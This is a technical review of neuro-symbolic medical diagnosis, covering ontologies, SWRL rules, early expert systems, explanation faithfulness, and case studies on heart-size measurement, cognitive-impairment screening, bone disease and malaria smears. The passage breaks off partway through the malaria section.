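# Using symbolic medical knowledge to constrain deep-learning diagnosis: methods, evidence and failures

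## Medical ontologies, rules and diagnostic networks: the background

Neuro-symbolic diagnosis combines two kinds of computer program. One is a neural network, which learns from labelled examples to recognise disease in a scan, a photograph or a clinical note. The other uses medical knowledge that people have written in machine-readable form, as if-then rules or as an ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. This written knowledge is called "symbolic" because each symbol in it stands for something a doctor could name, such as a lung, a haemorrhage or a diagnosis.

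Researchers combine deep networks with symbolic systems because each is strong where the other is weak. In the white paper *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue that deep networks don't explain their predictions and that nobody can verify how they will perform in a new setting. Symbolic systems can be inspected, but they take a long time to build and handle raw images and free text poorly. Supporters of the combination hope it will produce systems that are understandable to doctors, internally consistent, trustworthy and able to keep working in new hospitals. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

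### What the networks take in and put out

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel (three for a colour photograph). A CT or MRI scan is a stack of such grids. The network passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The multipliers, called weights, usually start out random, and training adjusts them without anyone specifying which features of the image to use. For each image, a program compares the network's output with the answer an expert supplied, computes a penalty for the mismatch, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

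In classification, the network assigns one or more findings or diagnoses to the whole image. Given a retinal photograph, for example, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each label, such as 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). Users choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Because that choice affects the error rates, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Hassan, Guan and colleagues, 2022) already listed high values, with 0.97 for a network that classified diabetic retinopathy and 0.975 for one that detected cataract on ultrasound.

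Segmentation labels each pixel with the structure it belongs to, so the output is a map of the same size as the image. In work on glaucoma, for example, a network outlines the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. The usual measure is the Dice score, the overlap between the predicted region A and an expert's reference region B:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

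If the network marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 120 and they share 88, the Dice score is 176/220, or 0.8. Written medical knowledge can be applied more fully to a segmentation than to a single output score, because a rule can refer to the size of a region or to what lies next to it. The program VoxLogicA2 uses this information to answer logical queries about the spatial layout of an image. *VoxLogicA2* (2026) describes how the program incorporates nnU-Net, a segmentation framework that configures itself for each new dataset.

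Anyone with access to a network can read all its weights, but they are not labelled with medical concepts. The network can output a score of 0.93 without giving any reasons for it, and its intermediate values need not correspond to a haemorrhage or to anything else a doctor has a word for. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues report a study in which researchers extracted compact rules from networks trained on chest X-rays and showed them to clinicians. The heat maps of the networks' internal units did not reliably fall on medically relevant regions unless human experts had defined those regions. A segmentation is easier to check because a doctor can see that an outline is wrong, though not why the network drew it there.

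*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still fail to capture the computations that influenced a model's answer. Language models therefore may not escape the problem, even though they can give their reasons in text.

### The hand-written programs of the 1970s and 1980s

People encoded medical knowledge in computers by hand long before neural networks could interpret scans. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise on infections, consisted of if-then rules. Under one rule, printed in *Details of the Consultation System*, if an organism of uncertain identity is a gram-negative, aerobic rod, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on a scale from -1 to +1) that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see the rules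 that had established a fact. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight outside specialists rate prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases without knowing that a program had written some of them. The specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of ratings, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. The sample was small, but the blinding was better than in many later evaluations of medical software. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, reported its results on published cases chosen for their difficulty. It got 25 of 43 major diagnoses right, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who discussed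 the cases.

The knowledge bases of INTERNIST-1 and MYCIN were hard to expand. INTERNIST-1's took 15 person-years to build and held over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Its builders estimated that it covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses of internal medicine. Even at 75% coverage, the chance that the program knows all the diagnoses of a patient with three major ones is about 0.75³, or 42%. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective on MYCIN, called knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" because experts had to turn what they knew from experience into rules, different experts used different concepts, and one person had to keep the whole coherent. Doctors also had to type in the findings by answering some 50 or 60 questions per consultation. The MYCIN team never carried out its planned trial on the wards, and it retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978.

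Neural networks removed the typing and much of the rule-writing, because they learn from images and labels directly. They also removed the WHY command.

### Ontologies and what a reasoner does with them

MYCIN's rules expressed very different kinds of association in the same form. "All E. coli are gram-negative rods" is a definition, "streptomycin can cause deafness" is a causal claim, and an excess of left-handed patients among the infected at one hospital is a coincidence. MYCIN's builders came to think that separating these kinds would make a knowledge base easier to maintain. An ontology separates them by naming each relation. Unlike an ontology, a coding system such as ICD-10-CM standardises the names of diseases but, as Filice and Kahn (2021) note in *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*, lacks relationships between them.

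Three ontologies matter most for images. SNOMED CT, the largest multilingual health terminology, has more than 350,000 entries by Filice and Kahn's count and users in more than 80 countries. It links each disease to more general ones, to the body structure it affects and often to its cause. RadLex, with some 46,000 entries, was created because SNOMED CT lacked many of the terms radiologists need. It mostly covers anatomy, including which structures are parts of others. The Radiology Gamuts Ontology is the closest of the three to diagnosis. It connects 16,912 disorders, interventions and imaging findings through 55,564 causal links. For instance, thickened folds in the stomach wall "may be caused by" gastric varices, Ménétrier disease and 46 other conditions. These links list the possible causes of a finding but don't determine which one a patient has.

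Five lines in the manner of these ontologies, simplified for illustration, might read:

```
pleural effusion     is-a           pleural disease
pleural effusion     finding-site   pleural cavity
pleural cavity       part-of        thorax
heart failure        may-cause      pleural effusion
normal chest film    excludes       pleural effusion
```

An ontology can state that pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, is a pleural disease, and that an image showing it cannot be normal. These statements are axioms, which the ontology treats as always true. A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from an ontology. Given a patient with pleural effusion, it concludes that the patient has a pleural disease, even if nobody entered that. Given an image labelled both "normal" and "pleural effusion", it reports a contradiction. Developers usually write such statements in OWL, the Web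 Ontology Language, and can add if-then rules in its companion, SWRL.

Some definitions give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, so a reasoner can identify the concept from a description that meets them. SNOMED CT, for example, defines a viral upper respiratory tract infection as an upper respiratory infection that is also a viral respiratory infection, caused by a virus, located in the upper respiratory tract and involving an infectious process. Modern ontologies also allow a concept to have several parents. INTERNIST-1's builders had found a strict hierarchy inadequate because infectious mononucleosis is both a liver infection and a disease of the lymph nodes. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of disease features, places podagra, gout of the big toe, under both "gout" and "abnormality of the foot".

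A diagnostic rule goes further than these lines by linking signs to a conclusion. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues give a deliberately simple example, in which an enlarged heart (A) and an obscured diaphragm (B) indicate pleural effusion (C), or (A and B) → C. People still have to write such rules and keep them current, and mistakes in them pass into whatever system uses them.

### Where written knowledge can enter the system

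*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that no single taxonomy of neuro-symbolic systems is generally accepted, and sets out a well-known scale of six types, ordered by how tightly the neural and symbolic parts are integrated. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead groups systems by task, into rule mining, rule enforcement and program synthesis. For a diagnostic system, it is more useful to ask where the symbolic knowledge enters between the image and the diagnosis, since that largely determines whether the knowledge can change the diagnosis.

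The earliest point is the training loss. Developers add a penalty for breaking a rule to the penalty for a wrong answer:

total loss = data loss + λ × rule loss

The axiom that no image is both normal and abnormal can be turned into a simple rule loss by multiplying the two scores. An output of 0.9 for "normal" and 0.8 for "effusion" gives a loss of 0.72, while 0.05 and 0.8 give only 0.04, so training discourages the network from scoring both highly. The number λ sets how much a violation counts relative to an ordinary error. The rule can change diagnoses, but only through the network's weights, and afterwards nobody can identify which patients' diagnoses it changed. It is a soft constraint and is not checked once training ends. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that loss penalties permit trade-offs and do not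 guarantee compliance on future inputs.

Knowledge can also shape the architecture. A developer might compute the score for "pleural disease" as the highest of the scores for the specific pleural diseases, so no image can score higher for effusion than for pleural disease. This is a hard constraint, meaning that the way the system computes its output makes a violation impossible. A more drastic design has the network predict named clinical signs, or concepts, and derive the diagnosis from those alone. Either structure affects every case, so it can change any diagnosis. It guarantees a relation between outputs, but the scores themselves may still be wrong.

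A filter checks a network's finished output without changing the network. It can reject an impossible combination of labels, repair it or send it to a human. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe one such system for Spanish cancer notes, in which a language model proposes medical terms and a symbolic stage validates and disambiguates them against biomedical ontologies. Filters change diagnoses mostly by rejecting them. If an image is labelled both "normal" and "effusion", an axiom that the two are incompatible implies that at least one label is false, but not which. Filters also miss wrong diagnoses that don't contradict any axiom.

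An explanation added afterwards cannot change the system's diagnosis. Doctor XAI, another of Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues' examples, explains a network that predicts diagnoses from a patient's record. It generates artificial patients similar to the real one, using the ICD-9 disease hierarchy to judge which diagnoses are similar, and runs the network on each of them. It then fits a small decision tree to approximate the network's predictions. The tree matched the network's behaviour with a fidelity of up to 0.89, better than when the artificial patients were generated without the hierarchy. The explanation may still change the doctor's decision, and if developers use what it shows to retrain the network, later diagnoses can change as well.

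At the far end, the rules make the diagnosis. The network supplies signs or measurements, and a rule such as (A and B) → C derives the diagnosis from them. A doctor can read this last step in full, but any error the network makes enters the rule as a premise. Real systems often use symbolic knowledge at more than one of these points. For example, an application of SimpleMind, a software framework for medical imaging, checks breathing tubes on chest X-rays. Its knowledge base uses the spatial relations between chest structures to set the area in which a network searches for the tube. It also contains the placement protocol on which alerts to doctors are based.

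### One wrong diagnosis and seven terms

An invented case helps to distinguish the terms that people use to praise such systems. A network scores signs on chest X-rays, and the effusion rule above draws the conclusion. For a patient in intensive care who was X-rayed in bed, the system reports an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm, and concludes that there is a pleural effusion. The output satisfies every rule and contradicts no axiom of the ontology, and a radiologist would find the reasoning ordinary. But there is no fluid. A collapsed lobe of the lung is hiding the diaphragm, and the heart is of normal size. The network scored "enlarged heart" because of the word PORTABLE in the corner of the film, since patients too ill to leave their beds often had enlarged hearts in the hospital that supplied the training images.

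The output is perfectly consistent, meaning that it contradicts none of the stated rules. Consistency is easy to measure because a program can count violations without having the correct diagnosis. But it only measures agreement with the rules that somebody thought to write. The computer scientist John McCarthy once deliberately entered into MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it.

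The explanation is also plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to an expert. Plausibility differs from faithfulness, which means describing what actually produced the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an interpretation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when the explanation has legal consequences.

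In the invented case, the explanation is only partly faithful. The rule did fire on those two signs, so "therefore pleural effusion" accurately describes the last step, but "enlarged heart" does not explain how the network arrived at that sign. Marra and colleagues make the general point that such explanations are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not explain how the network produced its symbols. Faithfulness at this earlier stage is hard to test because researchers cannot directly observe why the network's internal process produced a given output. They rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness in language models as an open validation problem.

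Interpretability is broader and refers to how well a person can understand why the system gave its output. The case is a partial success on this count. A radiologist who reads "enlarged heart" can look at the heart, see that it is normal and reject the conclusion. A score of 0.93 for effusion, given alone, doesn't provide a finding to check.

Whether a radiologist checks the system's finding depends on trust, meaning how much they rely on the system. Trust is warranted when reliance rises if the system is right and falls if it is wrong. If a tidy explanation persuades a doctor to put a needle into the chest for fluid that is not there, it has increased trust but made it less warranted. To measure this effect, researchers need to study the decisions doctors make both when the system is right and when it is wrong. A questionnaire about how much doctors like the explanations does not measure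 whether their trust is warranted.

Finally, reliability means that a network stays accurate and its confidence stays calibrated on new patients, scanners and hospitals. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, about eight in ten of the cases scored 0.8 turn out to have the disease. A network that depends on the word PORTABLE may be accurate and calibrated where it was trained but do badly in a hospital that stamps its films differently. No rule about hearts and diaphragms would reveal this problem, and nothing in the film would look unusual.

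### What a fair test needs

When a system with an ontology beats an older system without one, the improvement may come from a better network, more images or more careful tuning instead of the ontology. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributes, can isolate the ontology's effect. It compares the same network with and without the symbolic part, using the same training data, training time, amount of tuning and test patients. Training usually starts from random weights, so a difference of a point or two may be luck unless each version is trained several times. A version with scrambled rules is also useful, because an extra penalty in the loss can help a network for reasons unrelated to the penalty's medical content.

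Published results differ a good deal in how well they isolate the contribution of symbolic knowledge. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues cite Mendel.ai, a commercial system that matches cancer patients to clinical trials. Compared with standard manual screening, it raised the correct identification of eligible patients from 24 to 50%. The product may well be useful, but the effect of its formalised eligibility rules cannot be separated from that of the language processing, which changed at the same time. A study of chemical toxicity in the same white paper isolates the symbolic part better, because it compared a model with and without prior training on a chemical ontology. Training on the ontology first shortened the later training and shifted the model's attention to more meaningful chemical groups.

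How to run the ablation depends on where the knowledge enters. A rule in the loss requires training the network twice, once with the rule and once without. A filter requires only one trained network, which can be tested with the filter on and off. An explanation added afterwards doesn't change accuracy, so only a study of its readers can show a benefit.

The choice of test patients matters as much as the choice of comparison. When Miller and colleagues evaluated INTERNIST-1, they reviewed 42 published cases and kept 19, because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each of the other 23. They reported this exclusion and reasoned that a program cannot diagnose a disease it has no entry for. The result of 25 correct diagnoses out of 43 therefore applies only to diseases already in the knowledge base, while a hospital must also diagnose patients whose diseases are missing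 from it.

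## SWRL rules that turn measurements into diagnoses

A diagnostic rule can start from a measurement instead of a sign that a network has scored. Once a network has outlined the heart on a chest X-ray, a program can measure the heart's width, and a rule can compare it with a limit that doctors use. SWRL can express such a rule. Ian Horrocks and colleagues proposed SWRL in 2004 to the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the OWL standard.

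### The parts of a rule

A SWRL rule has the form "antecedent → consequent": if everything on the left is true, so is what stands on the right. Each side consists of small statements called atoms, joined by "and". *DMTO*, which describes an ontology for diabetes treatment, lists the kinds of atom. A rule for an enlarged heart needs most of them:

```
ChestXray(?x) ^ imageOf(?x, ?p) ^
heartWidthCm(?x, ?h) ^ chestWidthCm(?x, ?c) ^
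swrlb:divide(?r, ?h, ?c) ^ swrlb:greaterThan(?r, 0.5)
   -> PatientWithEnlargedHeart(?p)
```

The caret means "and", and names that start with a question mark are variables. `ChestXray(?x)` is a class atom, which is true of any chest X-ray. `imageOf` is an object property that links the X-ray to a patient, while `heartWidthCm` is a data property that links it to a number. The atoms that begin with `swrlb` are built-ins, which are predefined functions for arithmetic and comparison. Here they divide the heart's width by the chest's and check whether the result exceeds 0.5. The rule applies to every combination of X-ray, patient and numbers that makes all the atoms on the left true.

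OWL alone cannot express this rule because its axioms cannot divide one number from a film by another. It also cannot express some relations between individuals. Shah, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing Automated Decision Support across Medical and Oral Health Domains*, give the example of a child of married parents. An OWL axiom can require that a person's parents are married, but not that they are married to each other. A SWRL rule can express this because it can use the same variable in several atoms.

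### A heart 15.2 cm wide

Suppose a segmentation network has labelled the pixels of a chest X-ray on which each pixel covers 0.2 mm. A short program finds the greatest horizontal width of the heart, 760 pixels, and of the chest cavity, 1,450 pixels. It converts these to 15.2 cm and 29.0 cm and writes them into the ontology as facts about a named film:

```
ChestXray(film17)
imageOf(film17, patient17)
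heartWidthCm(film17, 15.2)
chestWidthCm(film17, 29.0)
```

The reasoner looks for values that satisfy the left side of the rule. It finds film17 and patient17, divides 15.2 by 29.0 to get a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.524, and adds the fact `PatientWithEnlargedHeart(patient17)`. A ratio above 0.50 is the usual definition of an enlarged heart (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *The Performance of a Deep Learning-Based Automatic Measurement Model*).

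Some reasoners, including Pellet, can also explain a conclusion by listing the facts and rules that led to it. For this patient, the explanation would look roughly like this:

```
patient17 is a PatientWithEnlargedHeart because:
   film17 is a ChestXray
   film17 is an imageOf patient17
   film17 has heartWidthCm 15.2
   film17 has chestWidthCm 29.0
   rule: ChestXray(?x) ^ imageOf(?x, ?p) ^ ... -> PatientWithEnlargedHeart(?p)
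```

The ratio of 0.524 is not in the list, because the rule calculates it without storing it. A developer who wants doctors to see the ratio must write another rule that records it as a fact. More importantly, the explanation begins with the 15.2 cm measurement and does not cover how the network placed the outline.

Suppose the network drew the heart 40 pixels too wide and the true width is 14.4 cm. The true ratio is then 0.497, so the same rule would not have classified the heart as enlarged. The 0.8 cm error reversed the conclusion, and nothing in the rule can detect it. An axiom could reject a heart 40 cm wide, but 15.2 cm and 14.4 cm are both ordinary widths, and the explanation would look equally sound with either.

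Errors of this size are normal. Kim and colleagues compared a commercial network with two thoracic radiologists on 160 chest X-rays. They expected 95% of the network's ratios to fall between 0.046 below and 0.061 above the radiologists'. The example's shift of 0.028 equals the root-mean-square difference they found. The network agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, so the problem is the sharp limit, which turns ordinary measurement error into opposite diagnoses for hearts with ratios near 0.5. The median ratio in that sample was 0.52.

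In *Evaluation of the feasibility of explainable computer-aided detection of cardiomegaly*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) calculated the ratio from a network's outlines on 1,000 films. The average error was 0.023 overall but 0.058 on the 83 films where disease hid the border of the heart. On those films, specificity, the share of normal-sized hearts that the system correctly cleared, fell from 87% to 56%, even though the network's Dice score for the heart had been 0.955 on the validation images. The team judged that the method was of limited use without human intervention, although its reasoning is easier to follow than a score alone.

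Developers now also attach such measurements to language models. In Lee, Yoon and Choi's *CXReasonAgent* (2026), the language model does not receive the X-ray. It calls a program that measures the image and applies fixed clinical criteria, then puts the result into words. On one film the program measured a ratio of 0.42, while MedGemma, a medical model that reads images directly, gave about 0.6 and diagnosed an enlarged heart. The reference answers in the paper's benchmark of 1,946 dialogues come from the same measuring program, so a high score shows that the agent reports the measurements accurately, but not that they are correct. A separate manual review supported the program's output in 1,198 of 1,200 cases.

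### Unknowns, corrections and contradictions

A search for diabetics in a hospital database normally leaves out patients with no record of diabetes, as if they did not have it. An OWL reasoner treats their diabetes status as unknown because it makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement that nobody has entered may still be true. If a network does not report a pleural effusion, the reasoner will not conclude that there is none, and a rule for "enlarged heart without effusion" will not fire.

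Shah and colleagues encountered this limit in an ontology that links medical and dental conditions. It could not identify patients who had diabetes but no gum disease unless somebody had recorded the absence of gum disease. In tests on simulated patients, the ontology and its rules answered 62 questions and left 8 unanswered, which the team attributed to limits of this kind. Treating unrecorded findings as unknown is often sensible in medicine, where many tests have not been done. Developers can avoid the limit by entering "no effusion" as a fact whenever the network's score is low, but then every effusion the network misses is recorded as absent.

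Adding a fact in SWRL also never removes a conclusion. If a radiologist adds the correct width of 14.4 cm to film17 without deleting the wrong value of 15.2 cm, the rule still matches the wrong value, and the reasoner still classifies the patient as having an enlarged heart. The surrounding software has to delete the wrong value and run the reasoner again.

Standard SWRL rules also do not carry probabilities. An atom is either true or not, so a sign that passes the threshold for becoming a fact counts the same whether the network scored it 0.51 or 0.99.

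Contradictions cause a more drastic failure. If an axiom allows each film only one heart width, recording both 15.2 and 14.4 for the same film creates a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. From "the width is 15.2" it follows that "the width is 15.2 or patient 90 has gout". The second value implies that the width is not 15.2, so patient 90 has gout. In practice, a reasoner such as Pellet reports that the ontology is inconsistent instead of deriving such diagnoses, but one faulty record can then block conclusions about every patient loaded with it. Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2024), in *On the Potential of Logic and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe software that checks each fact on entry and rejects any that would create a contradiction. This check also allows a reasoner to filter a network's predictions.

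### Undecidability and DL-safe rules

Reasoners such as Pellet support OWL DL, a restricted form of OWL. Reasoning in OWL DL is decidable, which means that a program can answer every question correctly in finite time. It is no longer decidable if developers can add any SWRL rule.

When SWRL rules are added to OWL DL, a reasoner cannot always give an answer, because axioms can imply the existence of individuals whom nobody has named. If every person has a parent who is also a person, one named patient implies a parent, a grandparent and so on without end. OWL DL limits how axioms can connect these unnamed individuals, so they form roughly branching chains, and a reasoner can stop when the pattern repeats. Suitable SWRL rules can link individuals in different chains to form an endless grid. Such a grid can represent the run of any computer program, with each row holding the contents of memory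 at one moment. A reasoner that always gave an answer could therefore determine whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

DL-safe rules avoid this by applying only to individuals that have names in the ontology, so the number of cases to check is finite. With 1,000 named individuals, a rule with two variables for individuals has at most a million cases. Pellet treats SWRL rules this way. The restriction loses some valid conclusions. If the ontology has an axiom that every hepatitis patient has some infection, but no record names a particular patient's infection, a DL-safe rule about infections will not fire for that patient. The heart rule loses no conclusions, because the film and the patient both have names.

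Shah and colleagues write that their rules remain decidable because they use only named classes. That condition is not enough, because an axiom can name any complex class. The rules need to be restricted to named individuals.

### Eleven decision trees for cognitive impairment

Doctors set the limit of 0.5 in the heart rule, but a program can also learn limits from patients' data. *Early detection of mild cognitive impairment through neuropsychological tests in population screenings* (Gómez-Valadés, Martínez-Tomás and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The system takes scores from tests of memory, drawing and other abilities. It uses no deep network, but it is relevant here for how it turns a learned model into SWRL rules.

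The data came from 233 Spanish speakers aged 58 to 93, each assessed one to three times. That gave 520 cases, 309 healthy and 211 impaired. The team used 80% of them to train 11 decision trees, each on a different random sample. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the scores, and each path through it ends in a "leaf" that gives a classification. The team turned every leaf into one SWRL rule, but they do not report the total number of rules.

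One leaf classifies a person as impaired if the praxis score is at most 9.5, the score for copying a complex figure is above 14.75 but at most 24.5, and the result on a dot-joining test is above 32.5. The tree gave this classification a probability of 81.16%. The SWRL version has the same conditions, but its consequent is `pred_n(?p, 1)`, a vote for impairment that omits the probability. A leaf with a probability of 51% would produce the same vote.

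Another rule adds up the votes, and two out of 11 are enough for a diagnosis of impairment. The team set the bar this low because a screening programme should miss few patients. The choice matters a good deal:

| Votes needed | Accuracy | Impaired cases found | Flagged cases that were impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.5% | 89.6% | 65.4% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 70.0% | 82.6% |
| 6 (majority) | 81.7% | 63.0% | 87.5% |

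With two votes, the system scored 0.830 on F2, a measure that gives more weight to finding cases than to avoiding false alarms. A standard ensemble of the same type with more trees scored 0.832. A random forest, another ensemble of trees, had a lower F2 score, 0.820, but a higher accuracy, 84.5%. Translation into SWRL therefore lowered performance little, but it could not have improved the diagnoses, because the rules reproduce what the trees had learned. It added a record of each vote and the reasons for it, though the team did not test whether that record helps clinicians. They also treated repeated assessments of one person as independent cases. If the same people appeared in the training and test data, the reported accuracy is probably too high.

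Gómez-Valadés and colleagues ran the system on 354 new cases, and it diagnosed 340. Nine of the other 14 contained almost no data, but five lacked only some scores, which left one or more trees without a vote. In one of these five, three trees had no vote, but the rest had cast enough votes for impairment. The reasoner still gave no diagnosis, because the rule that adds the votes needs all 11 numbers and, under the open-world assumption, a missing vote does not count as zero. The team suggests adding up the available votes by hand. Another 55 rules, one for each pair of trees, would also work for positive diagnoses, since two votes for impairment are enough regardless of the others.

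The learned Spanish rules did not transfer to a Norwegian dataset of 834 people, which used almost entirely different tests, so the team trained 11 new trees and generated new rules. These reached 82.9% accuracy. The team could reuse the ontology because it already described the Norwegian tests, but the result does not show that the Spanish rules work on Norwegian patients.

### Whether anyone can read the rules

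For a single patient, one leaf in each tree fires, so the explanation is 11 rules and a sum. Checking the whole model means reading every leaf of every tree. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) warns that lists of more than about 10 rules can be surprisingly hard to interpret. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a user study of a model that predicts patients' risk. Participants rated the output easier to interpret when the researchers simplified its presentation than when they showed the raw rules.

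However, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points to evidence against the assumption that experts prefer short rules, and argues that longer ones can be more convincing. Another option is to approximate the whole ensemble with one small model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares methods of approximation, and the most compact one needed two to five decisions for classification. A doctor could read that in seconds, but a model this small may disagree with the ensemble about the patient being diagnosed.

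The content of learned rules is a bigger problem than their number. Chandra, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *A Diagnosis and Treatment of Liver Diseases*, put 36 rules from a decision tree and 21 from medical guidelines into one ontology, and both sets include a rule for hepatitis C:

- The guideline rule diagnoses hepatitis C if a test for the virus's genetic material is positive.
- The tree's rule diagnoses it if four blood values are low enough: AST at most 53.05, ALP at most 52.3, bilirubin at most 11.0 and ALT at most 9.25.

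A doctor can see why the guideline rule should work. The decision tree's rule is just as easy to read, but it infers a viral infection from a low level of ALT, a liver enzyme that hepatitis usually raises. If ALT is 9.3 instead of 9.25, a neighbouring rule applies and the diagnosis becomes "potential signs" of liver disease. These limits describe 615 patient records but do not explain the disease. As printed, the two hepatitis rules cannot contradict each other, because one concludes `HepatitisC_Patient` and the other `isHepatitisCpatient`, which a reasoner treats as unrelated unless an axiom connects them. Chandra and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.3% for the decision tree but no separate figure for the guideline rules.

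Expert-written rules can give a reason at each step. In Shah and colleagues' ontology, one rule infers that a patient with poor oral hygiene who has a tooth surgically removed is at risk of bacteria entering the blood. If that patient also has congenital heart disease, another rule infers a risk of infection of the heart's lining, and a third recommends preventive antibiotics. A dentist who disagrees can point to the step that is wrong. A GP and two dental surgeons checked these rules, which is practical for a few dozen rules but slow for hundreds. Expert rules can also be wrong, but the experts who wrote them can say what evidence they are based on.

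### A bone-disease system that exists mostly on paper

The cognitive-impairment and liver systems start from test results, so they aren't affected by a network's errors in reading an image. Systems that pass a network's output to an OWL reasoner are rare. Herron and colleagues followed up a survey of 476 papers that combined machine learning with web technologies such as OWL, and found only five that used OWL reasoning. They also describe a system for robot-assisted surgery that closely resembles the heart example. One network recognises the current step of an operation, another predicts the next, and Pellet uses SWRL rules to infer the phase of surgery and the instruments in use.

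Dao and Ly (2025), in *Ontology-Based Knowledge Representation for Bone Disease Diagnosis*, propose something more ambitious. An ontology would guide networks that outline and classify bone disease on X-rays, answer doctors' questions and combine images with laboratory results. For a tumour in the thigh bone, for example, it would limit the possible locations and lead the classifier from "tumour" to "benign" or "malignant" and then to a specific type. Most of this remains a plan:

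| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Ontology | Seven main classes, including diseases, symptoms and treatments, with relations between them |
| SWRL rules | Printed examples, with no reported output from a reasoner |
| Patient data | 1,247 cases from a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, 70% of them injuries |
| Segmentation and classification network | A design, with no trained model or test result |
| Question answering and combined diagnosis | Designs and invented examples of output |

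The abstract states that experimental validation "remains pending", but the results section claims that validation on the 1,247 cases demonstrates "practical applicability". It gives no accuracy, Dice score or other measurement. The published formula for "ontology-guided attention", which is supposed to align the network with medical knowledge, is the standard attention formula found in most language models and has no term for the ontology.

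The printed rules also need correcting. The "SWRL rule" for osteoarthritis is an OWL class description, with no arrow or consequent. It would fit many painful bone diseases that limit movement in people over 50. The rule for bone infection is `Osteomyelitis(?o) ^ Antibiotics(?a) -> requiresTreatment(?o, ?a)`. Dao and Ly intend it to standardise antibiotic treatment according to the pathogen, but it does not mention a pathogen, and the variable `?a` matches every antibiotic in the ontology. A reasoner would conclude that each patient's infection requires all of them.

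## Malaria blood smears: a logic reasoner that rejects impossible labels

*Semantic Explanation for Malaria Diagnosis* (Jillahi, Usman and Nche, 2026) compares results with and without a reasoner, whereas Dao and Ly reported no output from one. A network first labels malaria parasites in photographs of blood smears. The reasoner, Pellet, then discards any of those labels that contradict an ontology, and a new network learns from the rest.

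Four species of the parasite Plasmodium mainly infect humans: P. falciparum, P. vivax, P. ovale and P. malariae. Inside a red blood cell, a young parasite looks like a ring. It grows into a larger trophozoite, then either divides as a schizont or becomes a gametocyte, the form that mosquitoes pick up. Laboratories need to identify the species because treatments differ. P. vivax and P. ovale can leave dormant parasites in the liver, which require an additional drug, primaquine (Issah, Delahunt and Mukamakuza, *SGMCE*, 2026).

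### From 500 labelled images to 6,000

Outlining parasites by hand is slow. *Deep learning applications in parasite microscopy* (2026), a review of published systems, found only six segmentation studies and suggests that the effort of pixel-level labelling may explain why there are so few. In the malaria study, three pathologists labelled 500 images at about 35 minutes per image, or roughly 290 hours. Labelling all 6,000 images would have taken about 3,500 hours.

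Jillahi and colleagues instead trained SegNet, a segmentation network, on the 500 images and used it to label the others. The risk of this shortcut is that a second network will learn the first one's mistakes. Developers often keep only the labels in which the first network is confident, but a network can be confident and wrong. The team therefore checked the labels against an ontology. For each parasite, a program turns the network's labels into facts, roughly like these:

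```
parasite41   hasSpecies   P. falciparum
parasite41   hasStage     Schizont
```

If the facts contradict an axiom, the program discards the label. The ontology extends NCBITaxon, a standard taxonomy of organisms that classifies species but does not describe their life stages, so the team added axioms about stages and visible features. They then trained a second SegNet, with the same settings, on the labels that passed.

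The second network does not contain the ontology, so its predictions can still break the axioms, and 7.4% of them did. The filter is a hard constraint on the training labels but only a soft influence on the final output. Pellet also outputs only "consistent" or "inconsistent", which gives a network no direction for adjusting its weights. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) describes a consistency check that does provide one, so developers can use it during training as well as afterwards.

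### Which labels are impossible

Because of the open-world assumption, Pellet rejects a combination only if somebody has written an axiom that excludes it, such as "no P. vivax parasite is a ring".

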